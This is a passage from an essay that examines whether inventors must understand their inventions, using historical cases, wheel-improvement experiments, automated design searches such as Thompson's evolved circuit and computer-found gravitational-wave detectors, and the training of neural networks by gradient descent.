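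By then chemists knew the drug's composition and how to make it. Doctors learned what dose to give and found that it reduced pain and fever but could upset the stomach. Nobody knew how it caused these effects until 1971, when the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. This also explained the upset stomachs, since some prostaglandins protect the stomach's lining. Mokyr remarks that neither doctors nor patients need to know this to use aspirin, though it may be essential to scientists who want a painkiller with fewer side effects. Drug companies later used a more detailed version of the explanation to design painkillers that were gentler on the stomach. Merck withdrew one of them, Vioxx, in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, so the explanation, though good, was missing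 something important.

General anaesthesia is the least understood of the three. On 16 October 1846, at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, the dentist William Morton had a patient breathe ether vapour while a surgeon operated on a tumour in the patient's neck. Morton knew that ether made people insensible and that they woke after they stopped breathing it, but neither he nor anyone else could explain what it did to the brain.

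Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it is needed to put a tadpole to sleep. This suggested that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. But in 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also inhibit a protein from fireflies, with no membrane present, at about the doses that put animals to sleep. Researchers have since found several proteins in nerve cells that anaesthetics act on, but they still don't agree on how these effects produce unconsciousness. Anaesthetists rely on measurements instead, such as the concentration of vapour in the lungs at which half of patients don't move when the surgeon cuts.

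Each of these inventors understood something about his invention, as a defender of the maker premise could point out. Newcomen understood the mechanics of his pump, and Hoffmann knew which chemical reaction he was running, though not why the drug it produced relieved pain. The premise is harder to defend in Morton's case. Even if he only found a new use for an old chemical, somebody had to originate surgical anaesthesia as a procedure, and whoever did could not explain it.

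### A wheel that got faster

Historical cases leave room for doubt about what the inventors understood. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi therefore tested people's understanding directly, in an experiment run in Lille and published in 2019. They built a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each. Each participant had five tries at setting the weights so that the wheel would roll a metre down a sloping track as fast as possible. The next person in the chain then received the last two settings and their speeds. There were fourteen chains of five people.

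The wheel's speed depended on how easily it spun and how good a start it got. Weights near the hub make a wheel easier to spin, while weights placed high and forward give it a better start. But moving a weight outwards to improve the start also makes the wheel harder to spin. With 12 positions on each of the four spokes, there were 12⁴, or 20,736, possible settings, and each chain had only 25 tries.

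On their last tries, the first people in the chains averaged 123.6 metres an hour and the fifth averaged 145.7, closing about seven-tenths of the gap to the fastest possible speed of about 154. After their tries, participants looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. This is a reasonable test of explanatory understanding, since participants had to predict what happens when the weights move. Their understanding did not improve along the chains, even though the wheels got much faster. The first people averaged 4.60 right answers and the fifth averaged 4.47, where guessing would give about 3.3.

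In another 14 chains, participants also wrote down a theory of the wheel for the next person. Speeds rose at much the same rate as in the chains without theories. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both factors, and 18 received one that was irrelevant. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, apparently because they mostly built wheels that fitted the theory and so never saw what the other factor did. In both versions, though, participants put the weights in sensible places more often than chance would explain, so they had some useful intuitions from the start.

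A group in Lyon led by François Osiurak doubted the result. In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud had argued that accounts of how technology improves over generations focus on social skills such as teaching and imitation and neglect people's ability to reason about physical things. The group noticed, as they recount in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, that "no difference" was never the right answer in the Lille test. Participants who assumed the three answers were equally common would have chosen it about a third of the time and been wrong each time they did.

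In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) built a similar wheel with a steel axle, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without the "no difference" answer, and added a control group who never used the wheel. They reported that this time understanding rose along with speed. The misleading "no difference" answer in the first test could explain part of the disagreement. It lowers the fifth person's score as much as the first's, so it can't by itself erase a rise. But it also narrows the range of scores, which makes a small rise hard to see with only ten questions.

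A third group, in Gothenburg, repeated the experiment with 90 participants. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) also scored the written theories from 0 (nothing correct) to 4 (a full account of both factors). These scores rose by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to have built faster wheels. Scores on the wheel-comparison test had no clear relation to wheel speed or theory quality. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels but then had to compare pictures of them. They also doubted that studying students at a computer, some of whom didn't at first notice the real wheel in front of them, could reveal much about how early humans came to make bows and arrows.

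The Gothenburg result weakens the claim that understanding didn't improve, but it doesn't show that understanding made the wheels faster. Someone who inherits two fast wheels can work out a decent theory from them, so good wheels could lead to good theories, which is the order Dennett described for schoolchildren learning to count. Osiurak's group has continued to argue the opposite. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, by Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, offers an alternative to the view that people copy blindly and keep what works.

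Other experiments address the narrower claim that understanding is unnecessary for improvement. A review, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, covers chains of participants who improved paper aeroplanes, baskets and hand-axes, and concludes that selectively copying successful solutions is enough. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* describes a task in which no principle connects an artefact's design to its score, so participants can learn only from their own and other people's trials. People can't improve at such a task by working out why some designs score better. Real devices do follow principles, though, and people who have a chance to understand them usually understand some.

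It matters little for the maker premise which group is right. In all three experiments, people came close to the best possible wheel within a few generations. If the Lyon and Gothenburg groups are right, the participants also learned something about wheels along the way, but the premise requires that nobody could have produced a better wheel without being able to explain it.

### Understanding as a condition of further progress

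A defender can concede that people may first stumble on a technique without understanding it, but still argue that someone must find out why it works before people can keep improving it or adapt it to new conditions. The refrigerator worker with the wrong pipe is stuck for this reason.

*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes this argument with manioc, a root that releases cyanide. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has described how people in the Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter manioc and let it stand for days before they bake it, though they can't say what each step is for. The poisoning can take years to show, so someone who skipped the slower steps would notice nothing wrong at first. The tradition works as long as people follow it exactly. But Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa without the whole procedure, and cyanide poisoning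 from badly prepared manioc is still a problem in parts of the continent. Someone who knew about the cyanide could have worked out which steps mattered.

Mokyr has developed this into a theory of economic history. He distinguishes prescriptive knowledge, which is instructions for doing things, from propositional knowledge, which is about how nature behaves. A technique's *epistemic base* is the propositional knowledge it rests on. The base is wide if people know a lot about why the technique works. At its narrowest, it contains only the fact that the technique works, and Mokyr calls such techniques "singletons". Ether was nearly a singleton in 1846.

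On this theory, inventors who keep tinkering on a fixed epistemic base get smaller and smaller improvements, just as a farmer who keeps adding workers to one field gets less and less from each. A wider base lets inventors tune a technique deliberately and avoid projects that can't succeed, such as turning lead into gold by chemistry. *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?* (Mokyr, 2001) presents evidence that before about 1750, breakthroughs in shipbuilding, firearms, pumps and textile machinery each led to improvements that gradually petered out. After 1820 the improvements kept coming, and Mokyr argues that this was because the bases were widening, partly through what people learned from the new machines. Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025) credits him with showing that innovations can keep generating one another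 only if there are scientific explanations of why they work.

Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, tested part of the theory on about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Titles at the time often ran to the length of a short abstract. He used a language model trained on historical text to estimate how innovative each title was for its field and how much it drew on the other kind of knowledge. He then estimated the elasticity

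β = ∂ ln(innovativeness) / ∂ ln(borrowing)

in both directions, from theory to practice and from practice to theory. A positive β means that, within the same field and year, works that borrowed more were more innovative. In the early seventeenth century β was negative or close to zero, and it first became positive around 1740, which fits Mokyr's dates. Borrowing from unrelated subjects such as poetry and drama showed no such change.

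This is good evidence that the two kinds of knowledge came to reinforce each other. It is weaker evidence about explanation, because propositional knowledge covers much more than knowing why things work. Koschnick counts encyclopaedias as propositional, and Mokyr counts a catalogue of trade winds, which a captain can use without knowing why the winds blow. Mokyr also allows the knowledge behind a technique to be false. Engineers drained swamps because they believed bad air caused malaria, and the draining worked because it removed mosquito breeding sites. If false beliefs and lists of facts can support progress, progress doesn't always require explanatory understanding.

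People greatly improved the bicycle while their explanation of one of its most important properties, its ability to balance itself while moving, was incomplete. Mokyr wrote that a rider needn't understand the mechanics of a bicycle, but that nobody would build bicycles if this knowledge, "possibly in a rudimentary and incomplete form", existed nowhere. Makers had arrived at something like the modern bicycle by the 1880s. For a long time, the usual explanations of why a moving bicycle can stay up by itself were the gyroscopic effect of the wheels and the way the front wheel trails behind the steering axis. In 2011, a group of engineers built a riderless bicycle with neither effect, and it still balanced itself.

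The Cornish engines also went on improving for decades before physicists had a correct theory of heat, and natural selection has produced new adaptations for more than three billion years with no epistemic base. So progress on a narrow base doesn't have to stop. It usually seems to need more trials, as the brewer needed 211 brews instead of 31, and human inventors can run only so many. Anyone who can run millions of trials, as a computer sometimes can, may get much further before stalling.

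Mokyr's theory is more convincing for devices whose parts are useless on their own. He finds it hard to imagine anyone arriving at magnetic resonance imaging by trial and error, without some idea of why it works. A scanner needs a strong magnet, radio pulses at the right frequency and a great deal of mathematics to turn the signals into a picture. If any one of these is missing, there is no picture, so a tinkerer would get no sign of being close, as with the combination lock. The scanner's inventors did not have to guess because they knew the physics.

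David Deutsch thinks explanations matter for a different reason. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he defined the "reach" of an idea as its ability to solve problems beyond those it was created to solve. The theory that the Earth's tilt causes summer and winter also implies that Australia has summer in December and that other tilted planets have seasons. A farmer's rule about when to sow wheat works well in one valley but may fail in the next. Deutsch argued that biological adaptations are never explanatory and rarely have much reach beyond the situations in which they evolved.

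Deutsch himself discussed one exception. The genetic code took its present form when all life was single-celled, yet it can specify elephants. Ether has a fair amount of reach too. Morton could not have said why it worked, but doctors could use it for almost any operation. An explanation would also have let them design the next anaesthetic, which his discovery did not.

This limits how well the defender's fallback answers the forecast. Without an explanation, it may be hard to build a whole family of related technologies or to adapt one to new conditions, but Hawking and his co-authors imagined a weapon, and one working design would be enough. And, as with Ann's pump, the somebody who understands the technology could be a machine.

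These cases also don't show that a technology can be impossible to understand in principle. Physicists took nearly 140 years to work out the theory of the steam engine, and pharmacologists took 72 years after aspirin went on sale to find out how it works. After 180 years, researchers can explain part of what anaesthetics do, and they expect to explain the rest. But nobody can tell from a long wait whether an explanation is merely late or impossible to find, just as an engineer in 1800 couldn't have known which was true of his steam engine.

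## Designs found by automated search

A computer can search for better designs much as the brewer did, but it can sometimes run thousands of trials a second instead of one a day. Since the 1990s, engineers have used such searches to find circuits, antennas and plans for scientific instruments, and some of the results baffled the engineers themselves. These cases test the maker premise better than aspirin or ether does, because the engineers recorded what they had asked for and what the computer did, and in several cases they later spent weeks or months trying to explain the result.

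### The search loop

In automated design, a computer proposes, scores and selects designs without a human choosing their details. People must supply four things: an encoding that represents any candidate design as a string of numbers, a test that either simulates what the candidate would do or tries out the real thing, a score that turns the test result into one number, and a rule for choosing which candidates to try next. The computer then keeps proposing, testing and scoring candidates until the score stops rising.

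Suppose an engineer wants a pattern of metal that will guide radio waves across a chip. She divides a small square of the chip into 25 by 25 cells, each of which is either metal or empty. Each layout can then be encoded as a string of 625 ones and zeros, so there are 2⁶²⁵, or about 10¹⁸⁸, possible layouts. A computer that had tested a billion billion layouts every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶.

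The success of an automated search depends heavily on its rule for proposing candidates. The simplest rule is to change one part of a design and keep the change if the score rises. A genetic algorithm instead keeps a population of designs. It copies better designs more often than worse ones, makes a few random changes in the copies, and sometimes joins part of one design to part of another. A faster method is available when a design's settings vary smoothly, such as how much light a mirror lets through. The computer calculates how a slight change in each setting would affect the score, then adjusts all the settings at once in the direction that raises the score.

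Automated search doesn't require anyone to know why a good design works, but the engineer has to express what she wants as a number.

### A circuit that worked on one corner of one chip

One of the earliest searches produced the most puzzling design. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kilohertz (kHz) tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a 10 by 10 corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells engineers can rewire with software. Eighteen bits set each cell's function and connections, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit.

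The task would be easy with a clock to time the incoming waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while one cycle of the tones lasts roughly a hundred thousand times as long. Many people thought a hundred such cells could not do the task.

He used no simulator either. The computer loaded each string into the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. The score was

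*F* = (1/10) × | *k*₁ Σ *i*(1 kHz bursts) − *k*₂ Σ *i*(10 kHz bursts) |

where each *i* is the output voltage added up over one burst. Thompson chose the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂, which are nearly equal, so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero. A circuit scores well if its output is high for one tone and low for the other, and it doesn't matter which.

The search began with 50 random strings. In each generation the computer kept the best one and bred 49 others from the better scorers, with an average of 2.7 random changes in each. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations the best circuit roughly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800 only one fault remained, a rapid flicker during the 10 kHz tone, and by about 4,100 the circuit looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The run of 5,000 generations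 took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

Thompson then tested which cells mattered by holding the output of one cell after another constant and checking whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. Thompson suggested that they might affect neighbouring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. The chip's makers intended its cells to be fully on or fully off, and digital designers follow rules that keep them that way. The search was not restricted by these rules, and the circuit it produced relied on how the transistors behave between those two states.

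The circuit also relied on the conditions of the experiment. The chip stayed within about five degrees of 31 °C during the search, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. When he loaded the same configuration into a different corner of the chip, the score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population was nearly perfect there, and a hundred more generations restored full performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

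Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to explain how the circuit worked. They watched its power consumption, traced its internal signals, simulated it, rebuilt it from separate components, and searched the records for its first ancestor that had responded to frequency at all. They found that whenever the input went high, the whole circuit froze within about 20 nanoseconds. It stayed inactive until the input fell again, which took 500 microseconds (millionths of a second) for the low tone and 50 for the high one. Within 200 nanoseconds of that fall, the output had settled at the right value, so something in the chip had registered the length of the pulse while the circuit was inactive.

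The researchers never established what caused the effect. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt circuit reproduced it, so it depended on some detail of the chip itself. They guessed that a stray capacitance, an unintended store of electric charge, slowly filled or emptied during the pulse. They could explain most of the rest, including how the other cells turned this tiny difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells influenced the circuit because they lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical. The researchers also showed that the circuit was unlikely to start malfunctioning after months of use, because every pulse reset it completely.

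So the people best placed to understand the circuit had good operational understanding of it, but their explanation of how it worked was missing a central part. Nothing suggests that the missing part is impossible to find. Stray capacitance is an ordinary effect, and nobody had much reason to keep investigating a tone detector that works on one corner of one chip.

The difficulty may go beyond one unknown effect, though. Engineers usually keep a system understandable by dividing it into parts, giving each part a job, and limiting how the parts affect one another. Only the encoding or the score would make a search do this. Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, called the tone circuit's structure and behaviour "foreign to conventional design and analysis". There may be no answer to what job each cell does, but an engineer can still find out other things, such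 as what would happen if the pulse were longer.

Layzell had a similar surprise in an experiment with Jon Bird, also at Sussex. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, and their search found one with an excellent output but nothing in it that could oscillate. According to How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!*, the two eventually worked out that the circuit was a radio. It was using the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, and amplifying them. The article concludes that people risk being "fundamentally incapable of understanding" machines that arise in this way. The story is poor support for that, since Bird and Layzell did come to understand the circuit. It better supports a warning that a test score measures how a device behaves where the test takes place, since this one would presumably have stopped producing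 a wave in a room without computers.

### An antenna and some wireless chips

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, which put three small satellites into orbit in March 2006, carried an antenna found by automated search. A contractor had already designed a conventional one from four wires wound into a helix. A team at NASA's Ames Research Center, including Jason Lohn and Gregory Hornby, specified the sending and receiving frequencies, the signal strength required in each direction, and a space about 15 cm across that the antenna had to fit into. They encoded each wire shape as a list of instructions for building it, such as how far to go forward and how far to turn. A standard program calculated the radio waves each shape would send out.

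The antenna that flew looks like a bent paper clip. In tests of an earlier round of designs, a pair of evolved antennas was 93 per cent efficient, compared with 38 per cent for a conventional pair. NASA then changed the planned orbit, which changed the directions in which the signal had to be strong. The team changed how the search scored designs, ran it again and had a new design in about a month.

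Because search can be that fast, redesigning a device may not be a severe test of whether someone understands why it works. With a good simulator and a search program, the refrigerator worker with the wrong pipe might have had a working refrigerator within weeks while still believing that the compressor makes cold.

Engineers understand the ST5 antenna in the sense that they can calculate the current at every point along the wire and add up the resulting waves. For a helix, they can also explain in one sentence why the shape suits the purpose. The current turns as it climbs, so the wave it sends out rotates too. They can't explain each bend in the ST5 wire this way, because the bends work together and explaining why they work takes more or less the whole calculation.

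The same is true on a larger scale of the wireless chips that Kaushik Sengupta's group designs at Princeton University. Chips for very high radio frequencies contain small metal structures that split, combine or filter signals. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, an earlier paper from the group, explains that designers usually start from a familiar arrangement and adjust the sizes, partly by experience. In inverse design, they start from the behaviour they want and let a computer look for any shape that produces it. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a wider range of structures. A trained neural network predicts how each layout will behave far faster than a computer could solve the electromagnetic field equations,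 so the search can try many more layouts.

The resulting layouts look like random blotches. The group has used them to make amplifiers that work over a broad range of frequencies, and James (2025), writing for the trade site All About Circuits, reported that the method cuts the time and cost of design. Sengupta said in his university's announcement that the structures can work better, but that humans cannot really understand them. News outlets repeated this remark widely, but it describes what an expert sees when he looks at a layout. He didn't report that anyone had studied one for months and failed to explain it.

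Sengupta also said that people remain essential because the program produces faulty layouts as well as efficient ones, according to Electronics For You's *AI Driven Design of Advanced Wireless Chips*. An engineer can often spot a fault in a conventional layout by eye because she knows what each part is for, but to find one in the program's layouts she has to simulate the layout or measure the finished chip.

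In *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta extended the method to antennas of almost any shape and said they were looking for non-intuitive designs. *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* describes how researchers used search to design three patterned surfaces for controlling radio waves, including an absorber, and then built them. In 2026 a team in Florida used inverse design and 3D printing to make a microwave power splitter, according to FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design*. All of these devices are useful and obey well-known equations, but some may have no explanation shorter than the calculation itself. People could then check every line and still be unable, in practice, to hold the whole explanation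 in mind.

### Detectors that took months to explain

The best-documented case is a set of designs for detectors of gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from events such as collisions of black holes. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) in the United States sends laser light along two four-kilometre arms arranged in an L shape. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, a difference detectable in the returning light. Physicists spent decades refining this design.

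Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a computer to search for better gravitational wave detectors in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, which appeared in Physical Review X in 2025. Ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, even before anyone chooses distances or reflectivities. Checking each layout was impractical, so they turned the choice of layout into a choice of settings. They defined a large grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, all with adjustable properties. The computer can effectively remove a mirror from this grid by setting it to let all the light through. The smallest grid they describe has up to 187 such settings and the largest 463.

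The team tested each design in a simulator that gravitational-wave physicists already used. Designs scored higher for sensitivity over a chosen range of frequencies and lower if they would overheat the optics or blind the light sensors. The team measured sensitivity at 100 frequencies in each range. With fewer, the computer returned useless detectors that responded only at the exact frequencies tested. Bird and Layzell's radio had the same kind of fault.

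After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, the search produced more than 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a planned upgrade. To make the comparison fair, the team had also optimized Voyager's settings by computer. The best design for observing the aftermath of neutron star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimized Voyager. A detector that can detect events 4.1 times as far away covers about 4.1³ times as much space, so this design might observe nearly 70 times as many such events. The best design for supernovae was 1.6 times as sensitive on average.

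These figures come from simulations. The team calculated that heat in the mirrors would cause unacceptably high noise in the designs they had simplified, so they had to rerun the search with a longer minimum distance between components. They say the designs still need detailed study of noise, light loss and control.

Rana Adhikari had led the team that optimised LIGO's detectors in the mid-2000s, so he was as well prepared as anyone to interpret the results. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, he said the first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". They had no symmetry and far too many parts. The same article reports that his team came to understand a design after months of work, so the quotation on its own does not confirm the forecast.

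The physicists first used a program that set each component to one extreme or the other and removed it if the sensitivity hardly changed. This got rid of most of the lasers. They then simplified further by hand until they could recognise familiar pieces and ask what each one contributed.

In the general-purpose design, the light passes through an extra three-kilometre section, which acts as a filter, before it reaches the sensor. Random fluctuations in a laser beam push the mirrors about, and this motion disturbs the reflected light. Because the disturbance is related to the fluctuation that caused it, the right filter lets physicists measure the light in a way that makes the two largely cancel. Russian physicists had worked out this principle decades earlier, but nobody had built a detector that used it. The design also adds to the principle by having the filter send a little light back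 into the detector. The team calculated that this makes the detector 1.4 times as sensitive at 30 hertz as it would be with the filter sealed.

The researchers understood in the full explanatory sense how the supernova design amplifies the signal, because they could test their explanation directly. They suspected that the design works by letting light push on mirrors weighing only ten grams. When they made the mirrors infinitely heavy in the simulator, so that light could not move them, the roughly thousandfold amplification disappeared.

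The third design, for neutron stars, was the least intuitive and the least fully explained. To get a version simple enough to explain, Krenn and colleagues gave up half of its sensitivity. Their explanation therefore leaves out some of what made the original design so good.

Krenn had faced this problem before with experiments on entangled photons, particles of light that share a single quantum state. His first design program, MELVIN, produced layouts that took days or weeks to understand. Scientific American reported that he and his colleagues could understand the output of its successor, THESEUS, almost at once. A later program, PyTheus, represents experiments as networks of points and lines. It produced a design for entangling photons that had no shared past. The design looked nothing like the accepted method, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. A separate mathematical analysis showed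 that it would work, and a group in Nanjing built it in December 2024.

How hard a design is to explain depends partly on how people encode it and whether they have the computer remove useless parts first. But explaining a design still takes people's time, while searching for one takes only computer time. The 2023 paper explains three of the more than 50 detectors in detail. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* quotes Krenn as saying that machines can now find superhuman solutions and that people's task is to understand them. Klimesch and Krenn's *Computational Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* argues that new tools for analysing such designs will be essential. If searching speeds up more than explaining does, a growing share of working designs will go unexplained, even if people could explain them.

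### Did the programmers understand the designs already?

A defender of the maker premise can reply that all these devices came from people who understood what they were doing. Physicists wrote the simulators from laws they knew, and engineers chose the components, the encoding and the score. On this view, which is close to Samuel's, the computer only worked out the consequences.

David Deutsch gives a version of this reply in *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a chapter on artificial creativity. He doubts that artificial evolution creates any knowledge in experiments where a robot learns to walk. The knowledge of how to walk may have come from the researcher, who built a robot with suitable legs, wrote useful subroutines for moving them, and adjusted the set-up until it worked. He suggests a fairer test, in which nobody has tailored the robot or its programming language to walking.

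He is right that people contribute a great deal to these searches. Thompson's earlier attempts failed because his score depended only on whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, so circuits got no credit for small improvements, and he had to invent a better score. The detector team filled their grid with components that physicists already knew to be useful, and made sure the Voyager design would fit into it.

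Adhikari and his colleagues had the simulator, knew how every mirror in it behaved, and had chosen the score themselves. They still needed months to find out how one of the detector designs worked, because understanding why an arrangement of parts does the job takes more than knowing how each part behaves.

A score leaves out the reasons too. *ADAPT for Science* (2026), which hands the detector search to a system of several AI agents, gives the formula for the noise of a design *x* at a frequency *f*:

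*H* = √( *N*² + (4 × 10⁻⁹ *A*)² + (10⁻⁸ *f* *B*)² ) / *D*

Here *N* is the quantum noise, *A* and *B* are how strongly the output responds to fluctuations in the laser's brightness and frequency, and *D* is how strongly it responds to a gravitational wave. A good detector has a low *H*. The formula contains nothing about three-kilometre filters or ten-gram mirrors, so someone who understands it knows what a good detector would achieve but not what design would achieve it.

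The reply is stronger as a claim about what people could come to understand. With a simulator, they can find out in minutes what would happen if the mirrors were heavier or the filter were sealed. Someone who only reads off the results doesn't yet understand the design by de Regt's test, which requires recognising the consequences without doing the exact calculation. But a few dozen well-chosen questions brought Adhikari's team most of the way to understanding the design. This supports Wiener's "sooner or later", at least for designs that come out of a simulator people wrote.

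Researchers have since begun to automate more of the design process. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) reports training a neural network to stand in for the slow simulator. The network's predictions aren't computed from explicit physical laws, but researchers can still test the final design in the original simulator. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) describes a program called IfoScout that learns from rewards, so it can also make choices that don't vary continuously, such as which material or component to use. In both the IfoScout work and the multi-agent system, people still set the limits or the score. They supply less knowledge about how to search, but neither system provides a clearer example of a design beyond human understanding than Thompson's 1996 circuit.

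Thompson's circuit is the hardest case for the reply because there was no simulator that could have contained the understanding. It also comes close to passing Deutsch's fairer test. Nobody had tailored the general-purpose chip to recognising tones, and the encoding was the chip's own settings. The chip's makers understood it as a set of digital switches, but the circuit worked by an effect that this description leaves out. Thompson supplied the task and a carefully adjusted score, but he could not have supplied the timing mechanism because nobody knew about it.

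Deutsch could answer that a circuit that works only on one piece of silicon and within a ten-degree temperature range has almost no reach, so it contains little knowledge, if any. That seems fair, but it doesn't support the maker premise. Deutsch counts the adaptations of plants and animals as knowledge, although no one understood them when they arose. So even if the knowledge in such experiments comes from the researchers, as he claims, they don't necessarily understand the device.

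A better defence is that the circuit is not a technology, because people could not reliably reproduce it on another chip. However, they could produce a similar circuit by running the search there for another hundred generations, and it would be just as hard to explain. If Thompson brought these circuits about, he did so without knowing how they distinguished the tones, so the maker premise is false. If he did not, then no agent did, because a genetic algorithm has no more aims than natural selection has.

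## Trained networks: a known procedure with a poorly understood product

Thompson's search set 1,800 bits by trial and error, whereas the companies behind today's chatbots use calculation to set billions of numbers. Their systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on these numbers, called weights. A procedure called gradient descent, not an engineer, sets the weights by starting from random values and improving them a little at a time. The procedure is simple enough for a student to learn in an afternoon, but nobody can fully explain the networks it produces.

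### One update by hand

Suppose an engineer wants to predict, from the temperature of a kitchen, how long the refrigerator's compressor will run each hour. She guesses that a straight line will do:

*ŷ* = *wx* + *b*

Here *x* is the temperature in tens of degrees, *ŷ* is the predicted running time in tens of minutes, and *w* and *b* are the two weights. She has two measurements. At 10 °C the compressor ran for 20 minutes in the hour, so *x*₁ = 1 and *y*₁ = 2. At 30 °C it ran for 40 minutes, so *x*₂ = 3 and *y*₂ = 4. She scores any choice of weights by its loss, which here is the average squared error:

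*L* = ½ [(*ŷ*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*ŷ*₂ − *y*₂)²]

She starts with both weights at zero. Both predictions are then zero and the loss is ½ (4 + 16) = 10. Next she works out how steeply the loss changes with each weight. These slopes make up the gradient:

∂*L*/∂*w* = (*ŷ*₁ − *y*₁)*x*₁ + (*ŷ*₂ − *y*₂)*x*₂ = (−2)(1) + (−4)(3) = −14

∂*L*/∂*b* = (*ŷ*₁ − *y*₁) + (*ŷ*₂ − *y*₂) = −2 − 4 = −6

Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight a little will lower the loss. She moves each weight against its slope, and keeps the step short by multiplying by a small number called the learning rate, here 0.05:

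*w* = 0 − 0.05 × (−14) = 0.7

*b* = 0 − 0.05 × (−6) = 0.3

The new predictions are 10 and 24 minutes, and the loss has fallen from 10 to 1.78. A second update lowers the loss to about 0.35. After about 500 updates, both weights are within a thousandth of 1, which means the compressor runs for 10 minutes an hour plus one minute for every degree.

The engineer can explain this result. The weight *w* is the extra running time in a warmer kitchen, and it is positive because heat leaks into the box faster when the room is hot. But she knows what *w* means only because she defined it when she wrote the equation.

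### From two weights to billions

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Engineers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*. A token that the network thought 90 per cent likely adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one that it thought 10 per cent likely adds 2.3. The basic update is the same as in the refrigerator example, though in practice engineers use refined versions of it, and a computer finds the slopes for all the weights together by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion weights. Reading them aloud at one a second would take about 5,500 years.

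People choose the architecture (which calculations the network does, and in what order), the data, the loss and the learning rate. In later stages of training they also choose what to reward, such as answers that human raters prefer or computer code that passes a test. The training procedure then sets the network's weights.

Engineers understand a good deal about this. They can check every multiplication, and they can prove that a small enough step against the gradient lowers the loss. They also know some broad trends. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results:

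*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. With ten times as many weights and the same data, the loss falls to about 1.89. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. The Cornish mine engineers had the same sort of knowledge about their pumps, since they could predict how much work they would get from their coal without knowing why.

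Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.89 whether a model will be able to translate Welsh or find a bug in a program, and OpenAI admitted in the same report that some of GPT-4's abilities were hard to predict. Even when a model can translate Welsh, nobody can identify the weights responsible and explain why those values produce good Welsh when slightly different ones would not. Theorists also disagree about why training usually finds weights that work on new examples. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on images with random labels, and the networks memorised the labels perfectly. So the same procedure could apparently have memorised the real examples without learning anything that helped with new ones.

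### Who understood the grammar?

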